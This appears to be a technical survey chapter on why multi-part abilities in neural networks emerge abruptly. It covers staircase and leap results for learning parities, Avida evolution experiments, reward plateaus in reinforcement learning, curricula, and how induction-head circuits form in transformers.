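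### Staircases

A small change to the target can remove most of the difficulty. On the lone product *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃, a model's average squared error stays at 1 until it reads all three bits, when it falls to 0. The *staircase* *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ uses the same three bits, but the error falls with each one. A model that predicts zero has an error of 3, which drops to 2 when it reads *x*₁, to 1 when it also reads *x*₂, and to 0 when it reads all three.

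The staircase gives partial credit, but only in a certain order. At the start, *x*₁ correlates with the target, but *x*₂ and *x*₃ individually don't. Once the network reads *x*₁, it can respond to combinations that include it. Multiplying the target by *x*₁ gives 1 + *x*₂ + *x*₂*x*₃, which correlates with *x*₂. Once the network also reads *x*₂, multiplying the target by *x*₁*x*₂ gives a signal for *x*₃ in the same way.

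In *The staircase property* (2021), Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained the same five-layer network on a staircase target and on a single product of ten bits, with 10 hidden bits among 30 in both cases. On the staircase, the error fell almost to zero, and the network learned the terms in order from shortest to longest. On the single product, where the hidden bits could be any of about 30 million sets, it did no better than a trivial guess.

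Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, worked out which targets a two-layer network can learn when it sees each example once and the number of examples is proportional to the number of input bits. It must be possible to order the target's terms so that each adds at most one new bit. For example, *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃*x*₄ qualifies, because the four single bits come first and the long product then adds nothing new. The target *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₃*x*₄ fails, because its last term adds two new bits. They proved that this condition is necessary and almost sufficient, the exceptions being certain symmetric targets that meet it but still can't be learned with so few examples.

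### The size of the leap

Most targets fall between a full staircase and a single product. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, ranked them by their *leap*. The leap is the largest number of new bits that any one term adds when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. In *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ + *x*₂*x*₃*x*₄*x*₅*x*₆*x*₇, the terms add one, two and four new bits, so the leap is 4.

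Learning a target takes about *n*^(leap − 1) training steps, or about *n* steps if the leap is 1, ignoring constants and logarithms. With six hidden bits among 100, this gives:

| Target | Leap | Approximate steps |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃*x*₄*x*₅*x*₆ | 6 | 10 billion |
| *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃*x*₄*x*₅*x*₆ | 3 | 10,000 |
| *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ + … + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃*x*₄*x*₅*x*₆ | 1 | 100 |

A single reward at the halfway point reduces the training the task needs by a factor of about a million. Methods whose internal features stay fixed during training don't benefit, and they need on the order of *n*⁶ examples for all three targets.

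Each leap has its own plateau. In one experiment, the target had terms of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits out of 100, giving leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5. The test error fell in four drops separated by plateaus, and the last plateau was the longest, as the formula predicts. This is the saddle-to-saddle pattern from the previous section, with the number of new bits in place of the number of small layers.

The formula is a conjecture for ordinary networks. Abbe and colleagues proved a version of it for inputs drawn from a bell curve, a particular family of targets, and a modified training procedure that trains one layer at a time. They also assumed that the number of hidden bits stays small as *n* grows.

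When that assumption fails, a network has to build very long products as well as find the bits, and its depth starts to matter. In *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, Ren, Wang and Lee (2026) studied a target that contains products of two bits, then products of four made from two of those pairs, and so on up to all *n* bits. With 64 bits there are six such levels. They proved that a network with one more layer than there are levels can learn the target efficiently, because each layer combines what the layer below has learned. Their proof uses a training method that adjusts one layer at a time, not ordinary gradient descent. They also proved that networks whose depth stays fixed as *n* grows can't even approximate the target, if their weights and neurons are reasonably well behaved.

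### Ways around the barrier

The leap formula assumes that training uses each example once. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) showed that taking two steps on the same batch can make learning faster than the formula predicts. After the first step, a neuron's response to each example depends partly on that example's answer. The second step therefore partly uses transformed answers, such as their squares or cubes, which may correlate with a direction even when the original answers don't.

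In the simplest case, the input *z* is drawn from a standard normal distribution and the target is *z*³ − 3*z*. The average of the target times *z* is exactly zero, so a single pass through the data has no initial signal. The average of the cubed target times *z* is 324, a signal that gradient descent can pick up by reusing a batch. In simulations with 5,000 input dimensions and 15,000 examples, gradient descent that reused its batch found the right direction in two steps, while training on fresh batches had learned nothing after two steps. This result disproved a conjecture by Abbe and colleagues about how much reuse could help. *Repetita Iuvant* (2024) reports a similar effect in ordinary training with several passes through the data.

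Reusing data doesn't make every target easier to learn. Dandi and colleagues showed that symmetric targets stay hard, including the product of three normally distributed inputs, *z*₁*z*₂*z*₃. Parity also fails their criterion for targets that reuse makes easier. It takes only two values, +1 and −1, so any transformation of it is a rescaled and shifted copy, which has no more correlation with a single bit than the original. Repeated passes can still reduce the data needed to learn parity. Barak and colleagues found that networks could learn it from a fixed set of far fewer than *n*ᵏ examples, although some first memorized the training set and generalized only much later.

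Changing the inputs can help more. The lack of signal in parity depends on each bit being 0 or 1 equally often. Suppose there are three hidden bits and each bit is 1 only a tenth of the time. When one hidden bit is 1, the other two are usually 0, so that bit being 1 is good evidence that the answer is "odd". In the ±1 notation, the covariance between any hidden bit and the answer is about 0.23, and for every other bit it is zero. Kou and colleagues cite a 2023 result in which a curriculum that mixes such sparse inputs with ordinary ones makes parity learnable from a number of examples proportional to *n*.

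A trainer can also provide some of the parts. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) notes that revealing one hidden bit turns a three-bit parity into a two-bit one. With 50 bits, the leap formula predicts that this reduces the number of training steps from about 2,500 to about 50. The trainer can also write out the intermediate results. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) breaks a *k*-bit function into a chain of *k* − 1 operations that each combine two bits, and training on the written chain gives a signal for each operation.

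### A test for real abilities

Training can build a real ability step by step if one part lowers the loss by itself and each further part lowers it again. If the last three parts lower the loss only once all three are in place, the training time depends on those three, however many parts the ability has in total. In small transformers that Dong trained on parity, a five-part task with three parts missing took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as a three-part task with all three missing.

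Dong's estimates also suggest that language models are usually far from the parity extreme. In the parity experiments, each additional missing part multiplied the wait by at least 11. In Pythia, the factor was about 1.26, much smaller than a blind search over many candidates would produce. The Pythia estimate comes from fitting a waiting-time model to a few circuits, so the general conclusion is more reliable than the exact figure.

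The difficulty also depends on the training data. The lone product *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ and the staircase need the same three bits, but the difficulty disappears for the staircase because learning *x*₁ and *x*₁*x*₂ also reduces the loss. Similarly, a part of a language model may form because it reduces the loss on text unrelated to the final ability. A fair test therefore measures the loss over all the training text, since a score on the ability alone could stay at zero while useful parts were forming.

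## Training that rewards only the finished ability

Ordinary language-model training scores every token, but other kinds of learning score only the finished behaviour. In evolution, a gene spreads only if it helps the whole organism, and much of the later training of language models rewards only a correct final answer. In these cases, having only some parts of a capability brings no reward unless those parts are useful in another way.

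### Programs that evolve

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, studied this with Avida, a computer system in which small programs copy themselves with random errors and compete for processing time. Programs that get more processing time leave more copies. Each population began with 3,600 identical programs of 50 instructions that could only copy themselves.

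A program could earn extra processing time by computing logic functions on strings of 32 bits. The hardest function, EQU, compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write had 19 instructions. Computing EQU multiplied a program's processing time by 32, but only if all 32 bits were right. Each of eight simpler functions multiplied it by 2 to 16.

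| Functions that earned processing time | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| EQU and all eight simpler functions | 23 of 50 |
| EQU and six or seven simpler functions | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The EQU-only populations failed even though they tried more programs, on average about 21 million different ones compared with 12 million in the populations that earned time for every function. There are about 10⁷⁰ possible programs of 50 instructions, so a blind search covers almost none of them. No particular simpler function was necessary, since each was missing from at least one of the 23 programs that gave rise to EQU. Avida therefore offered many routes to the same ability, whereas a staircase target gives credit only in a certain order.

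### Parts that first served another purpose

An old objection to evolution is that a structure whose parts all depend on each other can't arise by small steps, because the incomplete versions would be useless. Proponents of intelligent design, the view that a designer made the complex features of living things, call such structures *irreducibly complex*. *Evolving Complex Stuff* (2004), a post on the evolution blog The Panda's Thumb, presents the Avida experiment as evidence against their argument.

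Lenski and colleagues took the first program to compute EQU in one population and disabled its 60 instructions one at a time. Disabling any one of 35 instructions destroyed EQU, so EQU is irreducibly complex by the usual test. But the program also needed 22 of those 35 for simpler functions, and nearly all 35 were in place before any program computed EQU. In 19 of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, a single mutation separated the first EQU program from its parent. Removing parts from a finished structure shows which parts it needs now but not how it arose, and Dong's removal tests on language-model circuits have the same limit.

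Some of the mutations leading to EQU reduced fitness. In the population the researchers studied most closely, the mutation just before the one that produced EQU destroyed one of the simplest functions and cut the program's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the EQU program, the program could no longer perform EQU. Exact gradient descent with small steps would not take this route, because it never increases the loss.

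Lenski and colleagues expected the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing an ability that builds on useful simpler ones. They replied that evolutionary theory requires this, and that EQU never evolved when the simpler abilities went unrewarded. The experiment refutes the claim that interdependent parts can't evolve in principle. It doesn't show that useful intermediate stages existed for any particular organ, which biologists have to establish case by case.

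### The push from an all-or-nothing reward

After the initial training on text, called *pretraining*, developers often use *reinforcement learning*. The model writes a complete answer, and an automatic checker gives a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the choices in successful attempts more likely.

Suppose a task has *n* steps, the model gets each one right with probability *q*, and it is rewarded only if every step is right. Its chance of success is *S* = *q*ⁿ. In the standard training method, the *policy gradient*, the model makes many attempts. For each attempt, the method calculates which small weight changes would make that attempt's choices more likely, and multiplies those changes by the attempt's reward minus the average reward.

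In the simplest case, each step has its own weight θ, and *q* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−θ)). The change that favours a right step is then 1 − *q*, and the change that favours a wrong step is −*q*. Let *R* be the reward, and let *C* be 1 if the step was right and 0 if it was wrong. The push on the step's weight is the average of

(*R* − *S*) × (*C* − *q*).

Multiplying out gives *RC* − *qR* − *SC* + *Sq*. The average of *RC* is *S*, because every step is right in a rewarded attempt. The average of *R* is also *S*, and the average of *C* is *q*, so the last two terms cancel. This leaves

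push = *S* × (1 − *q*).

The push on a step is the chance of full success times that step's own chance of error, so it grows with the quality of the other steps, as in the earlier product model. For a task of ten steps:

| Chance of getting each step right | Full success | Push on each step | Groups of 16 attempts with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0005 | 1.6% |
| 70% | 1 in 35 | 0.0085 | 37% |
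| 90% | 1 in 3 | 0.035 | 99.9% |

Even with exact averages, the learning curve has a plateau. Each step's success rate takes about 500 units of time to rise from 50 to 70 percent, while full success rises only from 0.1 to 3 percent. Going from 70 to 90 percent takes about 67 units and raises full success to 35 percent.

Real training estimates the averages from a limited number of attempts, which makes the plateau worse. When success is rare, the squared push divided by the variance of its noise is roughly the number of attempts times *S*, or the expected number of successes. *h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) proves the same scaling for a more general model in which the steps differ in difficulty. The number of attempts needed for a useful update therefore grows exponentially with the length of the task.

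### Why some runs learn and others don't

GRPO, a common method, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each attempt's reward with the average for that problem. If every attempt fails, all the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) measured how many successful groups a run needs. The researchers pretrained small language models on 9 million scripted games in which, for example, a key usually opens a chest but sometimes only another tool works. After the key has failed twice, switching tools is more likely to work. They controlled how often the games showed this switch, then trained the models with a reward only for winning. In 53 of 210 runs, the model learned to switch for all nine tested obstacles. In 138 it learned to switch for none, and in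 19 for some.

They could predict these outcomes before training from the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win. Across 400 runs, one in ten learned the switch when this number was about 10, half when it was about 35, and nine in ten when it was about 80. The total number of attempts predicted success less well. With 102,400 attempts in total, 9 of 10 runs succeeded with groups of 4 or 16, but only 1 of 10 with groups of 256, because a second success in a group adds little to the first.

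The threshold of 35 is specific to this game and training recipe, and a lower learning rate raised it two- to threefold. If it held for the ten-step task above, a small difference in starting skill would largely determine whether a model learns the task. Over 6,400 groups of 16 attempts, a model that gets each step right 40 percent of the time should produce about 11 successful groups, and one that does so 50 percent of the time should produce about 99. The weaker model would learn it in about one run in ten, and the stronger one in more than nine in ten.

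When the switch was too rare, training made it rarer still, because the key usually worked and training kept rewarding it. The models' small chance of switching fell by between a quarter and a half. At a level of rarity where no run had learned the switch, 15 of 20 runs learned it when given four to eight times as many attempts.

Larger models show similar thresholds. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a 7-billion-weight model that initially produced the rewarded behaviour about 3.5 percent of the time learned it after a 40-step plateau. A 1.7-billion-weight model that started at about 0.5 percent never learned it, though the two models also differ in other ways. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a 14-billion-weight model trained on about 280 real software bugs. Its average reward was still flat after 146 steps, and only about 5 percent of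 its attempts passed any test. Each attempt involved about ten commands, and a single reward at the end doesn't identify which of them mattered.

### Combining skills the model already has

Pretraining can shorten or remove the plateau by teaching the parts in advance. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) first taught a Llama model with 8 billion weights 25 functions that transform a string, for example by removing its vowels. The functions had meaningless names, so the model had to remember what each one did. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the correct final string, and tested it on functions it hadn't seen at that stage.

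A model trained on single functions got about 90 percent of single-function problems right, but less than 25 percent of two-function problems and almost none of the longer ones. A second model, trained on two-function problems, got 64 percent of new pairs right, about 30 percent of three-function problems and 15 percent of four-function problems, although it had trained on nothing longer than two functions. A third model, which instead imitated its own correct answers to the two-function problems, got only 15 percent of new pairs right.

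On three-function problems, models without this training failed mostly by ignoring the combination or misreading its structure. After the training, no answer ignored the combination, and the most common error was a mistake within a single function. The skill also carried over to Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. Accuracy with three numbers rose from about 17 to 35 percent, but only if the model had already learned the basics of the game.

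Yuan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning teaches new skills by combining old ones. But their model must have solved some two-function problems from the beginning, because the method discarded every problem on which all 16 attempts failed. The same kind of training can stall when the first rewarded problems are longer. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), accuracy stayed below 3 percent when reinforcement learning was applied directly to four-function string problems. Supervised training on combined examples raised accuracy to about 40 percent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50 percent with half the token budget of the direct attempt.

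*Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning gave no improvement on chained arithmetic problems, even though the model could do each part, unless earlier supervised training had included two-part examples. The paper notes that this conflicts with the result of Yuan and colleagues. Chain length may explain the difference. *Select and Improve* used reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts, while Yuan and colleagues used chains of two, which an untrained model is more likely to solve by chance.

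Practising skills separately seems to be enough for some tasks but not others. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately almost always failed on problems that needed both. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), Sun, Cao and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion weights to write simulations of bouncing balls. Each training problem added one complication, such as gravity or a moving box. On several unseen combinations of these complications, the model's success rate rose from near zero to between 60 and 70 percent. Sun and colleagues suggest that skills are easier to combine in code because a program can merge separate modules, whereas a mathematical problem may need a new line of reasoning.

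Reinforcement learning can also reduce the number of steps. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a transformer on simple rules for rewriting symbols, then rewarded only correct final answers. Training first made the single rewrites more reliable, then merged several of them into one. In the ten-step model, merging steps would raise the chance of full success even if the remaining steps were no more reliable. The merged rewrites appeared only when pretraining had organized the simple rewrites into longer procedures, so learning the individual rules wasn't enough.

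### Rewards for partly correct answers

Partial credit is easy to give on programming problems, because a checker can count how many tests a program passes. Sun and colleagues gave this kind of credit on puzzles in which the model writes a small program, in an invented language, that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given pattern. The untrained model solved none of these, even with 128 attempts at each, and training with an all-or-nothing reward produced no progress.

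Rewarding only the share of tests passed also failed. The reward rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than 1 program in 10,000 passing every test. A program can get much of this reward without using the right idea. For example, a program that rejects every robot passes every test where rejection is the right answer.

After a warm-up with the graded reward, training switched to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1 percent of programs passed every test, and then the success rate climbed abruptly to nearly 100 percent. The graded reward had brought the model close enough to succeed occasionally, and the all-or-nothing reward could then reinforce those successes. On a harder family of puzzles, the graded reward rose a little and stalled, and full success stayed at zero. Partial credit therefore doesn't guarantee a path to the finished ability,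 and even when it helps, the final gain can be sudden.

A reward can also be stricter than its designers intend. *Hints, Critics, and Teachers* (2026) reports that a model that answers questions about images scored 3.5 percent on mathematics problems when the checker required a particular answer format, and 43.4 percent when the researchers judged the same answers by their meaning. Under the strict checker, the model had to get the format right as well as the mathematics to earn any reward.

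### Starting with shorter tasks

A *curriculum* trains on easier problems first. Suppose the first nine steps in the ten-step model are 99 percent reliable and the tenth is 50 percent reliable. The push on the tenth step is then 0.23, more than 400 times the push when all ten steps are at 50 percent. Motwani and colleagues proved that, if the model keeps what it learned earlier, the number of attempts per update needs to grow only in proportion to the length of the task.

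They tested this on a 3-billion-weight model using chains of school-level word problems. Each answer feeds into the next question, and only the last answer earns a reward. The table gives accuracy by chain length.

| Training | 2 problems | 3 problems | 5 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 35% | 20% | 3.6% |
| Single problems only | 37% | 21% | 3.9% |
| Chains of five only | 43% | 20% | 1.5% |
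| Even mix of one to five | 13% | 2% | 0% |
| One, then two, up to five | 59% | 36% | 9.8% |

Only the gradual curriculum clearly helped on chains of three or more, although accuracy on chains of five was still under 10 percent. Linking problems appears to be a separate skill from solving them. The untrained model solved 83 percent of single problems, so it would have solved 69 percent of pairs if errors were independent, but it solved only 35 percent. *Composition-RL* (2026) also found that adding two-problem chains to reinforcement learning raised a 4-billion-weight model's accuracy on three-problem chains from 40 to 69 percent.

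A strict order may not be necessary if the training problems cover a smooth range of difficulty. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified transformer that can already do each step and must learn to carry out many in sequence. Beyond a critical length, the gradient from a final-answer reward starts out exponentially small, while supervised training on every intermediate step still works. Mixing lengths can overcome this. If each length is only a few times the previous one, progress on the shorter problems soon makes the next length learnable. If the gaps are large, performance on each new length stays flat for a long time and then rises rapidly. They found the same contrast in experiments on multiplication with different numbers of digits.

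The even mix in the word-problem experiment had no large gaps, yet it made the model worse on every chain of two to five problems. This may be because the theory assumes exact averages and a model that is nearly perfect at single steps, and neither assumption holds in practice.

The intermediate tasks also have to be relevant. Sun and colleagues trained their puzzle model on basic puzzles and then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty. A family about matching patterns in the tape led to near-complete success on the target puzzles, which also involve finding patterns. The model's success rate stayed low when the intermediate family treated the tape as a binary number.

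## How multi-part circuits form inside language models

Most of the experiments so far used tasks whose parts the researchers chose themselves. In a model trained on ordinary text, researchers have to find the parts by examining the network. They have done this most thoroughly for the circuit that continues a repeated phrase.

Suppose a story mentions someone called Ada Okafor, and a few paragraphs later the name Ada appears again. A model that has never seen this person's name can still predict "Okafor". If each name is a single token, the circuit works in three steps:

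1. At the first "Okafor", an attention head reads the token just before it and records "Ada" there. Researchers call this a *previous-token head*.
2. At the second "Ada", an induction head in a later layer searches for a position whose record matches the current token, and finds the first "Okafor".
3. The induction head copies the token at that position, which raises the probability of "Okafor".

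The circuit needs at least two layers, because nothing stored at the position of "Okafor" connects it with "Ada" until the previous-token head has acted. The induction head has nothing to match without the previous-token head's records, and those records don't change the prediction unless a later head reads them.

### A bump in the loss curve

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, identified induction heads by testing models on repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorized phrases can't help. They classified a head as an induction head if it attends to the token that came after the previous occurrence of the current token and raises that token's probability.

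Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. Every model with more than one layer went through an abrupt change early on, which appeared as a small bump in the loss curve. During this change, induction heads formed and the models gained most of their ability to learn from context. The researchers measured that ability by how much lower the loss is on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th.

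When researchers altered the architecture in ways that changed when induction heads formed, the timing of the capability gain shifted too. In small models, switching off the induction heads removed much of the gain. The researchers describe the causal evidence as strong for small attention-only models. For large models the evidence is correlational, so something else that changed in the same period could explain part of the improvement.

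The timing differs between model families. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) dates the change to roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training in the models of Olsson and colleagues. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) looked at three models with about a billion weights each. A Pythia model had at least three strong induction heads after about 6 billion tokens, the first 2 percent of its training. OLMoE and OLMo, which trained on different text, reached that point after about 20 billion and 23 billion tokens.

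Pythia's public checkpoints are too far apart to show the change in detail, so *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) retrained the smallest Pythia model and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. The heads that became induction heads scored steadily higher on an induction test while the other heads stayed inactive. This result doesn't explain why the heads changed so late or so fast.

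### Clamping parts of the circuit

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, looked for the cause in a transformer with only two attention layers. Each training sequence showed two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third character of the same kind as one of the first two. The model had to give the third character's label. The labels came from a set of five and changed at random between sequences, so the model had to find the matching character and copy its label.

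Guessing at random among all five labels gives 20 percent accuracy. The model soon learned to choose between the two labels in the sequence, which raised its accuracy to 50 percent. After a long plateau, the loss fell abruptly and accuracy reached 99.99 percent. The model did nearly as well on characters it had never seen.

Early in training, the 50 percent solution relied partly on first-layer heads that affected the output directly. In the finished model, cutting that direct path lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, because the first layer now affected the output through the induction heads.

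Singh and colleagues then grouped the circuit's computations into three parts: the previous-token step in the first layer, the step that matches the query to the right position, and the step that copies the label to the output. They trained the network again while *clamping* some parts, holding them at their finished values from the start. To keep the circuit simple, they left only one head active in the second layer.

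| Parts clamped from the start | Parts still to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | All three | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Previous-token step | Matching and copying | Sharper drop, over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | Previous-token step and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| Previous-token step and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth decline |
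| Previous-token step and matching | Copying | Smooth decline from the start |

Clamping only the first layer's attention, and not the information it copies, left the curve about the same. The abrupt change therefore needs at least two unfinished parts, as in the product model, where a part has no plateau once its partners are finished. However, clamping a part in the product model mostly shortens the plateau and leaves the final climb about as fast, whereas clamping in the transformer made the drop sharper.

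The experiment also explains why the circuit forms later on some data. Adding more kinds of character slowed the learning of matching but not copying, and adding more labels slowed copying but not matching. Either change delayed the abrupt drop. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction in language models for the same reason, although they tested only this small model.

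They also found that when all the second-layer heads were active, several became redundant induction heads. The strongest one alone reached about 98 percent accuracy, and the others did about as well without it. Switching off any other single head made almost no difference. A test that removes one head at a time can therefore miss heads that contribute, which matters for the removal experiments discussed below.

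### Why copying comes first in a minimal model

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analyzed a similar task mathematically. In their simplified transformer, with all weights starting at zero, training can change only 19 weight combinations, and only three of them grow large. One makes each label attend to the item before it, one makes the query attend to the matching label, and one copies that label to the output. Training only those three produced almost the same loss curve, shifted slightly earlier.

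Muşat and colleagues proved that the three numbers always emerge in the same order. There has to be an order because the numbers start at zero. While the copying number is zero, the output doesn't depend on what the second layer reads, so the gradient on the other two is zero. Copying does have a gradient, because even an unfocused head reads a mixture that contains some of the right label. Once copying works a little, better matching lowers the loss, and once matching works a little, it helps to have each label attend to its own item.

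This is staircase-like partial credit with very small steps. When the sequence has more pairs, the right label makes up a smaller share of the mixture, so the signal is weaker. The total learning time provably grows with the square of the sequence length, so a sequence twice as long takes about four times as long to learn.

### What happens on the plateau

If parts improve gradually before the loss falls, researchers should be able to see the improvement inside the network. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head to add neighbouring numbers. The first output copies the first input, and each later output is the sum of the input at that position and the one before it, with 17 subtracted if the sum reaches 17. For the inputs 3, 9 and 12, the outputs are 3, 12 and 4.

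The model learned the easy first output early and then stopped improving. For the rest of the sequence, it mostly repeated the same token. Within about 50 steps, about 80 percent of neighbouring outputs were identical, and the network's internal states at different positions had become nearly parallel, so the network barely distinguished one position from another.

Gopalani and Hu measured the share of attention on the right inputs, which rose from near 0 to about 0.8 over training. It rose noticeably between steps 50 and 150, while the loss barely changed. Multiplying the attention on the right inputs by ten made the model learn faster, and multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 made it learn more slowly.

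They also started training with some weights already at their final values. With the final attention pattern in place, the rest of the network learned quickly, with no real plateau. The plateau remained when they instead started with the final values for the layer after attention or for the token representations. This is consistent with the product model, because an attention score is itself a product of two sets of weights, and each set still learns slowly until the other has developed, even if the other layers are finished.

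The same repetition appears in large language models. In Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion weights, the internal states became nearly parallel within a few steps of training, and many outputs repeated a single token. In a 7-billion-weight OLMo model, the average similarity between internal states was 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600. These results show that real training starts with a similar degenerate stage, but they don't show that it causes the later jump, because it happens well before Pythia's induction heads form.

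On some tasks, accuracy plateaus several times during training, with a different circuit at each plateau. In *Beyond Induction Heads* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025), a small transformer was given four labelled items and had to work out which of three labelling rules applied to a new item. Accuracy plateaued at 30 to 40 percent while the model ignored the examples, then at about 75 percent while it used only their labels. It reached 100 percent once the model linked each item to its label. With several attention heads per layer, accuracy rose more smoothly because different heads specialized at the same time, but the circuits still changed abruptly.

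A partial solution can also slow learning when the final circuit doesn't use it. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* trained transformers on sequences in which each symbol's probability depends on the one before it. The models first learned to predict from how often each symbol had appeared, then changed quickly to the correct solution, which counts pairs of adjacent symbols. The researchers found evidence that the simpler solution delayed the correct one.

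### Attention patterns in Pythia

Baherwani and colleagues tested the same idea on real text in the Pythia experiment from the opening section, where transplanting attention patterns from just after a jump brought out most of the ability early. They chose the heads by transplanting each head's pattern separately and keeping the 16 with the largest effect. On the repetition task, these included a previous-token head and a copying head, both of which had changed from almost uniform attention to a clear pattern.

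They found similar changes on other tasks, including completing a word that had appeared earlier in the text and continuing a numbered list. In a task called *indirect object identification*, the model has to finish a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". One head attended mostly to "John" before the jump and to "Mary" after it.

Different examples of the same copying task started working at different steps, even though they depended on many of the same heads. In the 410-million-weight models, the sets of important heads for two examples overlapped by about 23 percent on average, compared with 5 percent expected by chance. Part of the sudden improvement on a single example may therefore come from that example crossing the threshold for a right answer.

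To see what makes an attention pattern hard to learn, Baherwani and colleagues trained small transformers to produce 16 output bits, each the parity of a few particular input bits. The loss fell in separate jumps as the model learned one output bit after another. In one jump they examined closely, two heads together learned to read the right inputs for one output bit.

When each output depended on eight input bits, a model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. Adding a bonus to the attention scores at the right positions let it learn the task in under 1,000. On another task, which applied a simple rule to neighbouring cells, the plateau lasted longer on longer sequences, but with the bonus it lasted about 100 steps at any length. In both tasks, the model was slower to learn which positions to attend to than to learn the rest of the computation.

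These results don't settle how the heads find the right pattern. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches independently, so more heads give more chances of success. This fits their finding that models with more heads learned better. The product model offers another explanation, that with more heads, one is more likely to start close to the right pattern. In language models, Baherwani and colleagues tested only simple abilities, and only in models with under a billion weights.

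### Dong's account of formation as a chance event

Dong argues that the last parts of a circuit have to line up in a single random attempt, and that getting all but one of them right earns nothing. The idea comes from the physics of freezing, where a crystal starts to grow once enough molecules happen to come together. The rate at which a circuit forms is

sites × attempts × drive × *e*^(−β*K*) − destruction.

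*Sites* are the attention heads available for a new function. *Attempts* is the rate at which training noise produces new arrangements. The *drive* depends on the share of training data that rewards the capability, and it is zero below a certain minimum. *K* is the number of parts that must line up, and β sets how much each one slows formation. If β is 2.4, each extra part makes formation about 11 times slower. *Destruction* covers whatever breaks circuits down.

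In this formula, the wait depends only on the missing parts. Dong tested this on parity, using small transformers that first mastered a smaller version of the task and then had to learn three more bits. With three parts missing, the median wait was 4,550 steps for a three-part task, 6,225 for a four-part task (1.37 times as long), and 5,412 for a five-part task (1.19 times as long).

This rules out the idea that the network must rebuild the whole circuit by chance, since two extra parts would then make the wait more than 100 times longer. It can't rule out a smaller effect of total size. Each setting had 8 to 16 runs, and the uncertainty ranges for the three medians all covered 1,275 to 8,050 steps.

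For real models, Dong relies mainly on the removal experiment described in the opening section. Dong looked at 120 combinations of capability, model size and checkpoint, but only 32 of them had the capability and at least two parts that were each necessary. In those 32, a median of 17 percent of the capability remained after one part was removed. More than a quarter remained in 10 of them.

The method also stops working late in training. At the end of training, removing any single head from the models with 410 million and 1 billion weights left copying accuracy at about 95 percent, so no one head was necessary. Singh and colleagues found the same redundancy. Dong therefore counts parts just after a capability appears, before spare copies develop.

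Dong states that one premise of the theory is unproved. The theory treats training as a particle that random kicks move around a valley until one pushes it over the edge. Its escape formulas assume that the particle explores the valley thoroughly before it leaves, and no one has shown that this holds when transformers train. Proofs about parity support the claim that learning becomes exponentially harder as parts are added, but they cover tasks without partial credit and don't apply directly to transformers.

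Dong also withdrew some evidence from an artificial task in which the network had to add several earlier tokens. With three or more tokens, the network found a shortcut that needed only two, so Dong no longer uses those runs to estimate how much difficulty each part adds to learning. The tests on real models cover two families, Pythia and OLMo, with at most 1.4 billion weights. Nearly all of the capabilities tested are simple ones, such as copying or subject-verb agreement.

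### The product model predicts the same results

The product model predicts the results of both the missing-parts experiment and the removal experiment, even though it has no randomness after initialization. Neither experiment therefore shows that circuits form by chance.

In a five-part circuit with two parts finished at 1 and three starting at 0.01, the finished parts only multiply the push on each missing part by 1. The missing parts therefore grow almost exactly as they would in a three-part circuit, and the product reaches one half after about 98 units of time, compared with 99 there. Compounding growth, like chance alignment, depends on the number of missing parts, not the total number.

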